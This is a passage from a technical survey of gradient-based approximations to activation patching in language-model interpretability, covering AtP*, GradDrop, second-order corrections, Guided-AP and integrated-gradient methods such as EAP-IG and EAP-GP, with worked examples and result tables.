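Most of their experiments concern gender bias. For the prompt "The technician told the customer that she", the metric is the relative change in how probable the anti-stereotypical continuation is compared with the stereotypical one. They compared the method with two searches that actually patch the heads. The first patches each head separately and selects those with the largest effects. The second, a greedy search, adds one head at a time, testing every remaining head at each step. The table shows the results for GPT-2 medium on the WinoGender sentences.

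| Method | Effect of 10% of heads | Effect of 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Masks | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

The masks did almost as well as the greedy search in a fraction of the time. At 10% of heads, though, choosing heads by their individual effects lost only about 8% compared with the greedy search, so interactions between heads were not a major problem there. Interactions mattered more in Llama-3.2-1B. At 10% of heads, those chosen by the masks had a smaller effect than those chosen individually (0.366 versus 0.450), but at 40% they had a much larger one (2.449 versus 0.366).

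The differences were much larger for what Yan and colleagues call MLP neurons, which are the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output. In GPT-2 medium, the best set of at most 5% of these neurons had an effect of 103 when chosen by single effects and about 68 million when chosen by the masks. Since the metric is a relative change, the second set shifts the model's preference between two pronouns by a factor of tens of millions. Such a set probably doesn't describe how the model ordinarily chooses a pronoun, because the search is for the combination of patches with the greatest effect, which may push the network into a state it would not normally enter.

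Yan and colleagues measured the effects on the same examples they searched over, and WinoGender supplies only 44 of these. The method also needs tuning to reach a given set size and may not find the best set. They did not compare it with EAP, because EAP selects edges to reproduce a behaviour, while their method selects components to maximise a change in the metric. Their results show that choosing components by single patches can miss better sets, but they don't show how a set chosen by attribution scores would have performed.

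## Errors of a single gradient and ways to correct them

A single gradient mispredicts the effect of a patch when the slope at the starting activation does not hold for the whole change. The three main causes are that an attention weight can saturate, effects along different routes can nearly cancel, and later layers can respond non-linearly to a large change. In 2024 Kramár and colleagues addressed the first two in AtP\*. In 2026 Zhang and Wang proposed a correction for the third, but for a single head it tends to take more computation than running the exact patch.

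### Saturated attention

When a head divides its attention between two positions, its weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$, where the gap is the first position's matching score minus the second's. At a gap of 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is only about 0.0003. If a patched key reverses the gap to −8, the weight falls by almost 1. The gradient estimate is the slope times the change of −16, which gives a fall of about 0.005, nearly 200 times too small. Taking the gradient on the other prompt doesn't help, because the curve is just as flat at −8.

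Kramár and colleagues saw signs of this in Pythia-12B on a pair of prompts asking which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and many of these greatly changed an attention weight.

Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. For a query, one combines its corrupted value with all the clean keys, which gives new weights $w'_k$ in place of the clean weights $w_k$. The estimate is then

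$$\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial w_k}$$

In the example, suppose the metric rises by 2 per unit of the first weight and does not depend on the second. The corrected estimate is −2, while the plain gradient gives −0.01.

Keys take more work because one key affects the attention of every later position. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Changing one matching score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, and Kramár and colleagues used this to avoid the full recomputation. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a patch raises the first to 0.75, the other two share the remaining 0.25 in the ratio 3:2, so they become 0.15 and 0.10. With this shortcut, correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

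The correction applies only to the attention step that a query or key enters directly. If an early head's output changes the query of a saturated later head, the estimate for the early head still relies on the later head's near-zero gradient.

### Cancellation between routes

A component's gradient adds up its influence along all routes to the output. When positive and negative routes nearly cancel, a modest error in one of them can reduce the estimate to zero. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.2. If the gradient gets the direct part right but overstates the indirect part by a quarter, the estimate is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the neuron drops off the shortlist. Averaging absolute scores over prompts does not prevent this, because the cancellation happens within a single prompt pair.

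Kramár and colleagues counter it with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. If $\hat I_\ell$ is a component's estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, its score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat I_\ell|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the neuron above is in the first of four layers and its negative route runs through the third. The four estimates are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the score is 1/3. This overstates the true effect of 0.2, but it is no longer zero. If only one layer carries the negative route, the score shrinks as the network gets deeper. In a 36-layer network, the same neuron would score 1/35, or about 0.03.

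GradDrop takes $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that if intermediate results are reused. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that the plain estimate had missed. To check that cancellation had caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues compared each neuron's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total for one neuron and 12.2 times for another, so indirect routes must have strongly opposed the direct one. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been among indirect routes.

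### How AtP\* performed, and a bound on what it misses

AtP\* combines the attention correction with GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each neuron, or each head's query, key, value and output, as a separate component at each token position. They counted the forward passes needed to compute the scores and then to patch components, highest score first, until they had found those with the largest true effects. This count measures how well the scores rank components, not how accurately they estimate the effects.

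Plain attribution patching beat every method that relies on patching alone, such as patching components in random order, patching random groups, or patching fixed blocks and then the components inside the most influential ones. AtP\* found the last few important components even sooner. Its advantage was much smaller when the goal was to find 90% of the important components, so the plain estimate had badly misjudged only a small minority of them. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights.

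Kramár and colleagues also used sets of prompts, including 120 indirect-object pairs. GradDrop helped less on these sets because routes whose effects cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. They therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair, but only the attention correction for attention components over a set of prompts. They did not compare their rankings with circuits that researchers had found by hand, and all their models came from one family.

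No correction guarantees that an important component gets a high score. Patching everything outside the shortlist would settle the matter but cost too much, so Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check:

1. Patch many random subsets of components.
2. For each component outside the shortlist, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that do not. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
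3. Find the smallest effect size such that a statistical test rejects, at 99% confidence for example, the possibility that any component outside the shortlist reaches it.

With a shortlist of 1,024 components, the check found a large missed effect fairly early in one test. In another, AtP\* had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling as the sample grew. When the study covers a set of prompts, this check takes far less computation than patching the whole shortlist on every prompt pair.

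The check assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up. Under a simple model of pairwise interactions, the bias in a component's estimate equals the fraction of all components included in each subset, multiplied by the component's total interaction with the others. The bound may therefore be unreliable in a network with backup heads, because their effects depend on which other heads are patched.

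### Curvature in later layers

Even without saturation or cancellation, the slope may change along the way. Zhang and Wang therefore add the leading error term, which depends on the Hessian $H$ and the change in activation $\delta$, to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

$H$ is usually far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. A first backward pass gives the gradient, and the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ is a single number. A second backward pass from that number gives $H\delta$, and the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ gives the term.

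The corrected estimate is exact in the earlier two-neuron example but poor for the saturated attention weight. The second derivative at a gap of 8 is about as small as the slope, so the correction only increases the predicted fall from 0.005 to 0.048, while the true fall is 0.999.

A multi-step version splits the change into $K$ equal parts and recomputes both slope and curvature at the start of each:

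$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\nabla m(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\Big], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

With five steps, the predicted fall in the attention weight is 0.949. In general, if the second derivatives change smoothly along the path, the bound on the error shrinks as $1/K^2$, where $K$ is the number of steps, so doubling $K$ divides the bound by four.

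Zhang and Wang also turn the correction into a reliability score, its size relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla m\cdot\delta|}$$

A value near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate by as much as the estimate's own size. The saturated weight scores about 8, which correctly identifies its estimate as one that a single correction step can't fix. The score can't detect errors that begin further from the starting point, for instance where the slope is constant at first and then changes abruptly.

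They tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score separated good from bad estimates much better when they left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects, for which a relative error means little.

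Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from later layers, not from a non-linearity at the patched component. This must be true for an attention head's output, because only linear steps lie between it and the residual stream. But it appears not to hold for MLP neurons. In their own results for Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they scored neurons before the non-linear function and 4.3% when they scored them after it. A patch has the same true effect in both places, so most of the 35.2% must come from the neuron's own function. The correction reduced that error to 11.7%, which is still higher than the 4.3% for uncorrected scores taken after the function.

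Their argument relies on a comparison in which the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. However, the activation function's contribution to the network's curvature is its own curvature multiplied by the slope of everything that follows it, and the comparison leaves out that slope.

### Reading the error figures

Zhang and Wang's main results cover the five heads with the largest true effects on each prompt set. The authors average the size of the errors on these heads and divide by the range of the true effects. The table shows some of the results for plain attribution patching and for one and five correction steps.

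| Model and task | Plain estimate | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
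| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

Five steps nearly eliminate the error on indirect objects in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that swapping the names moves this model's activations so far that the curvature at the starting point no longer describes the rest of the path, so the correction overshoots.

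On factual recall, where one token is replaced with a random one, the correction barely helps, and it is unclear why. If the steps were too long, averaging gradients along each head's own path should remove most of the error, since this gives the exact effect when the points are close enough together. With ten points, averaging left an error of 63.91% in Pythia-410M, almost the same as five correction steps. On indirect objects in that model, the error from averaging was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35, so adding points evidently doesn't remove the remaining error.

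In Zhang and Wang's table, one step, where it helps, typically removes between 4% and 62% of the error on the top five heads. The only larger reduction, 92%, is for greater-than in Gemma-2-2B, a task that they mark as incompatible with Gemma's way of splitting numbers into tokens. The table therefore doesn't support the 72–90% reduction that they report in their text.

The figures of 72–90% match the results for the median over all heads. In Pythia-410M on 55 factual prompts, the median head's error fell from 4.1% to 1.1%, a reduction of 72%, while the error on the five most important heads fell from 68.65% to 65.58%. Most heads have little effect on any given prompt, and their estimates were already good. A circuit search depends on the few heads that matter, so the smaller reductions on those heads are the relevant ones.

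Correction also affects rankings unevenly. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task, the seventh largest. The uncorrected estimate was 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Over all 144 heads, though, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects hardly changed, going from 0.568 to 0.567. On the greater-than task, five correction steps increased the share of the true top five heads that the ranking identified from 70.1% to 83.2%.

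Zhang and Wang also report that their correction has a lower error than AtP\* on attention heads in Pythia-410M (1.0% versus 2.9%). However, they had to reimplement AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, which is not how Kramár and colleagues define it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

### Whether a correction costs less than a patch

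Patching one head exactly takes one forward pass and leaves no approximation error. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction step and ten for five steps. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so correcting a single head once takes at least four times as much compute as patching it.

The paper presents its one-step correction as the only second-order correction feasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, because averaging gradients along a separate path for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that averaging requires 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes, roughly a thirtieth of the compute, or about 20 GPU-hours. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. Identifying the five most important heads and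 measuring the errors required patching every head anyway.

The correction is fast if one computes it for all heads together. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. However, the joint calculation answers a different question. If $\delta$ contains the changes of all heads, the term it assigns to head $i$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

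Only the first term on the right is the effect of patching head $i$ alone. The sum describes that head's interactions with all the other heads.

These interactions can make a correct estimate wrong. For the product $a_1a_2$ discussed earlier, where patching changes each activation from 1 to 0, the gradient correctly predicts a change of −1 from patching $a_1$ alone. The joint calculation adds +0.5, which changes the estimate to −0.5.

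A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), found that such interactions can be very large. On the indirect-object task, with all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B included, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times its own curvature.

They also compared how long the separate correction and exact patching take. The next table gives the average time for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, on indirect-object prompts. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

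| Method | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Plain estimates, with exact patches for the top-scoring neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One correction step for 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five correction steps for 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Exact patches for all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.24 |

Five correction steps on 256 neurons took longer than patching the entire layer. Even with one step, the correction took about eight times as long per neuron as a patch. On factual recall, where patching ran faster, the correction took about 20 times as long. A better implementation might narrow the gap, but correction would still leave some error, which patching does not.

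Correcting only the components with a high reliability score does not avoid the extra computation. Zhang and Wang report that this strategy achieved 97% of the full benefit on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task with 28% of the computation. But the reliability score contains the same term that the correction adds, so computing a component's score already produces its correction. For heads and neurons on a shortlist, patching is simpler and more accurate. The Hessian is more useful for studying where and why the estimates fail.

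### Guided-AP: learning the errors from a few patches

Patching a component shows its true effect and how far off its gradient-based estimate was. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses these observed errors to correct the estimates for unpatched components. This correction works if the errors have something in common.

On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. In roughly half of the prompts and layers that Zhang and colleagues examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons' errors did. The method has a budget of 256 exact patches per layer and uses it as follows:

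1. Sort the neurons by the size of their scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons drawn at random in equal numbers from the groups, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Take the median error and add it to the estimate of every unpatched neuron.
4. Spend the remaining 192 patches on the neurons with the largest scores and use their exact effects.

The median keeps a few extreme neurons from distorting the correction. If five errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.084, which would overcorrect most neurons. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

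The main comparison is between Guided-AP and a baseline that uses the same running time to patch the top-scoring neurons and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The table shows how much lower the average error was with Guided-AP.

| Model | Indirect objects | Factual recall | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

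The Gemma figures come from 100 groups of prompts per task, but the figure for indirect objects in Qwen3-32B comes from only ten. Zhang and colleagues also recomputed the reference effects with a more precise final calculation and found gains of 10–23% in Gemma, so rounding accounts for part of the difference.

The 64 neurons should be a representative sample, because the neurons with the largest scores have errors unlike those of the rest. Zhang and colleagues also tried learning the shift from the 256 top-scoring neurons, which would have made the separate sample unnecessary. This increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on indirect objects in Gemma.

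These gains barely help find the most important neurons. Both methods found the ten largest effects almost every time, and adding the same number to every unpatched score doesn't change the order of the signed scores. Guided-AP is more useful when many small effects must be accurate, such as when estimating the contribution of a large group of neurons whose effects are additive. The errors were also small to begin with. On a subset of the indirect-object prompts for Gemma, the relative error was 0.952% with Guided-AP and 1.292% with the extra patches.

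The time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy needed. Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer to bring the error on indirect objects in Gemma below 1%, while patching by score took 16.37 seconds because it needed 2,416 patches. On subject–verb agreement, 32 patches were enough, and patching was three times as fast as Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

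A second version relies on the fact that a component's error often recurs from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate the average effect of each attention head in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B over 100 new groups of prompts. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 other groups, averaged the errors for each head, and added the result to the head's average estimate. This required no patches on the new prompts. On factual recall, the correction reduced the error of the averages by 75–79%, although the measurements covered only 13–18% of the heads.

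When Zhang and colleagues estimated the average effects from these measurements alone, the error was 6 to 15 times larger than with the correction. An effect can vary a lot between prompts even if the error of its estimate is fairly steady.

But the learned correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues chose which heads to measure on each prompt by the size of their scores, so most of a head's measured errors came from prompts where its score was high. Those errors may not have been typical of the head. On subject–verb agreement, they found no reliable gain from the correction.

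Another method estimates the errors from curvature instead of exact patches. It multiplies each head's change by a random sign before computing a joint Hessian product, so that the interactions between heads average out over many repetitions. This reduced the error on factual recall by 46%, less than exact patches did, but it helped on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, where the exact measurements had been misleading.

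The reduction of 75–79% is relative to uncorrected estimates, which take almost no compute. For a study of 100 prompts, using the same compute for additional patches gave more accurate averages than the learned correction in every setting. Where the learned correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for its extra compute after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

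## Averaging gradients along a path

If the slope changes between the two ends of a patch, one can measure it at several points along the way and use the average. Integrated gradients, an attribution method for input features, does this, and EAP-IG applies the idea to edges. The averaging is exact when only one component moves. EAP-IG moves the whole prompt at once, which takes far less computation, but an edge's score may not match the effect of patching that edge.

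### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to divide a network's output among the features of its input, such as pixels. They compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, for example a black image, and move from one to the other in a straight line. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

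where $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line. The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the total change in the output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ rises, each feature moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. Multiplying each rate by the slope of $F$ with respect to that feature, then summing over features, gives the rate at which $F$ changes. Adding up that change along the path gives the whole difference in $F$. If only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, completeness gives that feature the entire change, so its score is exact. (Circuit researchers also use "complete" in a separate sense, for a circuit that leaves out nothing important.)

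Take the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ it rises by 0.993. Its slope is $5e^{-5x}$, which is only 0.034 at $x = 1$, so a single gradient there misses nearly all of the change. Since $x$ moves by exactly 1, the average slope is also the estimate:

| Points | Slopes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1.839, 0.677, 0.249, 0.092, 0.034 | 0.578 |
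| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 5, 1.839, 0.677, 0.249, 0.092 | 1.571 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.033, 1.116, 0.410, 0.151, 0.056 | 0.953 |

All three rules approach 0.993 as the number of points grows, but at different speeds. The rule in the second row, which Sundararajan and colleagues use, gives 0.874 with 20 points and needs about 50 to come within 5% of the true value. The midpoint rule is that close with five points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough for 5% accuracy, and they recommend checking whether the scores add up to the total change and adding points if they do not.

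Papers on circuits differ in which points they use. The original EAP-IG formula includes the clean end of the path and leaves out the corrupted end, as in the second row if $x = 1$ is the clean prompt. The formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the reverse, as in the third row. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints, which take no extra computation. Doubling the number of points cuts the error to about a quarter with midpoints, but only halves it with the other rules.

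### EAP-IG: blending the two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input. With five steps, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
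3. Run the model forward and backward on each blend, and store the slope of the metric at every component's input.
4. Average the slopes over the blends.
5. For each edge, multiply the difference in the sender's output between the two prompts by the average slope at the receiver's input.

With $e$ for the embeddings and $K$ for the number of steps, the score is

$$s_{u\to v} = (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\,e_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{K}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})}$$

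One step gives ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps, which takes about five times as long. On the three tasks where they varied the number of steps, 3 to 50 steps gave similarly faithful circuits. Unlike ordinary EAP, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as the metric, because its gradient is not zero on the blends.

### Blending one component's activation

One can also keep the prompt fixed and move a component's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value in small steps, averaging the gradient over the steps. If only that component and those downstream of it change, this is integrated gradients with the component's activation as the only input. Because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, the score approaches the exact effect of patching that component as the steps get smaller.

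Averaging gradients along a path is rarely worth doing for single components, because each point on the path takes about three times as much compute as an exact patch.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which looks for circuits of learned features, saves computation by moving together all the features in a sublayer, such as one layer's attention heads or its MLP. Each sublayer needs its own passes. For the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, five steps for each of 24 sublayers take 120 forward and 120 backward passes, which use about as much compute as 360 forward passes, whereas patching all 156 components one at a time takes 156 forward passes. Grouping is worthwhile when each sublayer contains thousands of features, but the score for each feature is no longer exact, because features that move together share the effects of their interactions.

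### Why EAP-IG scores are not patching effects

In EAP-IG, all the components' outputs change together, because they all depend on the blended prompt. Suppose two heads each output 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and both outputs rise steadily as the blend becomes cleaner. The table shows three ways the metric could depend on their outputs $x$ and $y$, with the scores that EAP-IG approaches as the number of steps grows.

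| Metric | EAP-IG score of each head | Effect of corrupting one head | Effect of restoring one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough: $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$ | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Both heads are needed: $xy$ | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| The heads contribute separately: $(x + y)/2$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

In all three cases the two scores add up to −1, the change from corrupting both heads, so they satisfy completeness. But the scores are the same in every case, while the effect of corrupting one head ranges from 0 to −1. This can help a circuit search. For example, EAP-IG finds both heads of the OR gate in the first row, which Conmy and colleagues built.

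EAP-IG can be wrong even when there is only one component. It moves the prompt in a straight line from corrupted to clean, but the activation of a component deep in the network may change slowly at first and quickly later. Suppose the metric is the square of a component's activation, and the activation is $\alpha^2$ when a fraction $\alpha$ of the blend is clean. Corrupting the component lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The metric's average slope with respect to the activation is 2/3 along the path, so EAP-IG predicts a fall of about 0.67, and using more steps does not remove the error.

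The error arises because EAP-IG averages the slopes before multiplying by the total change in the activation. Multiplying each slope by the activation's change over that step, and adding the results, gives the correct answer here. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines such a score, conductance, which is the part of integrated gradients that flows through a hidden neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that a neuron's total conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations follow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls averaging first a misspecified path integral, but a reasonable approximation if the activation changes at a fairly constant rate. Even conductance doesn't give the effect of patching one component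 when others change too, as the two-head example shows.

### How faithful EAP-IG's circuits were

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored the edges with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching, then used the scores in a greedy search to select circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where necessary. To measure faithfulness, they corrupted every edge outside the circuit.

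| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | With logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6, while exact patching soon passed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | Exact patching led up to about 500 edges, and both gradient methods passed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or later) | EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
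| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at all sizes |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | EAP-IG led by a wide margin, and EAP was only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement because it gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which much of the model depends on. It also selected many heads with no incoming edges, and removing these left its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

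On the categories task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, which even exact patching scores did not. Hanna and colleagues were wary of this result because the circuit might have left out heads that oppose the right answer. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two differed visibly, but computational limits prevented a comparison with exact patching.

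It is less clear why EAP-IG works. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes it as a more accurate approximation to activation patching, but Hanna and colleagues' results support this only in part. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching effects than EAP's did, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task. However, their average error was not consistently lower, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was better among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most in a small circuit.

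The intermediate blends may also matter less than the name suggests. Hanna and colleagues tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, and EAP-IG beat this simpler method only on subject–verb agreement. The simpler method's success can't come from being accurate in general, because for the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, the average of the two end slopes is 2.517, more than twice the true change. But it does give an edge a nonzero score when the slope is zero on only one of the two prompts.

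The method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* produced circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's but took longer. Hanna and colleagues also tested a version in the AutoCircuit software that blends every component's current output with its corrupted one in the same run. It did worse than EAP-IG on every task except the indirect-object task.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Hanna and colleagues used the same experiments to argue against judging a method by how much of a known circuit it recovers. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of zero. The equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%. On subject–verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from exact patching, but was much less faithful. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and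 still be unfaithful because it lacks one essential edge.

They found a similar problem when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Over all pairs of tasks, the share of components that two circuits had in common correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), but much of this correlation came from pairs with very high or very low overlap. The circuits for categories and capitals had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The categories circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both numbers. The categories circuit was also much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

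A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. Hanna and colleagues selected edges by the absolute value of their scores, partly to keep the heads that make the right answer less likely, but they could not show that their circuits included everything important.

### EAP-GP: letting the model choose the path

Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, so it does not determine which path to use. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). A straight line gives all the credit to the first input, because that input is smaller throughout. Changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it is simple and treats interchangeable inputs alike, although they conceded that choosing between these two answers is somewhat subjective. They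 also claimed that no other path has this symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and derive the method from other sets of axioms.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight line is a poor choice for circuits because it can spend much of its length where the metric is saturated. For an edge in the indirect-object task, they found that the slope was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Most of a five-step average may then come from only two or three points. Their method replaces the line with a path that depends on the model. Starting from the clean prompt, each step measures how far the model's output is from its output on the corrupted prompt and moves in the direction that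 reduces this distance fastest:

$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\,\big\|G(\gamma_j) - G(x')\big\|^2$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the current point, $G$ is the model's output and $x'$ is the corrupted end of the path. The edge score is again the average slope along the path multiplied by the sender's change between the two prompts. Zhang and colleagues write the rule for a component's activation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes the method, instead describes a path through the input embeddings, which works for all edges at once.

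The table shows faithfulness in GPT-2 small for circuits of different sizes.

| Task | Edges kept | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 1.0% | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Indirect objects | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Indirect objects | 2.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.0% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 2.5% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
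| Categories | 2.5% | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Capitals | 2.5% | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gender bias | 2.5% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

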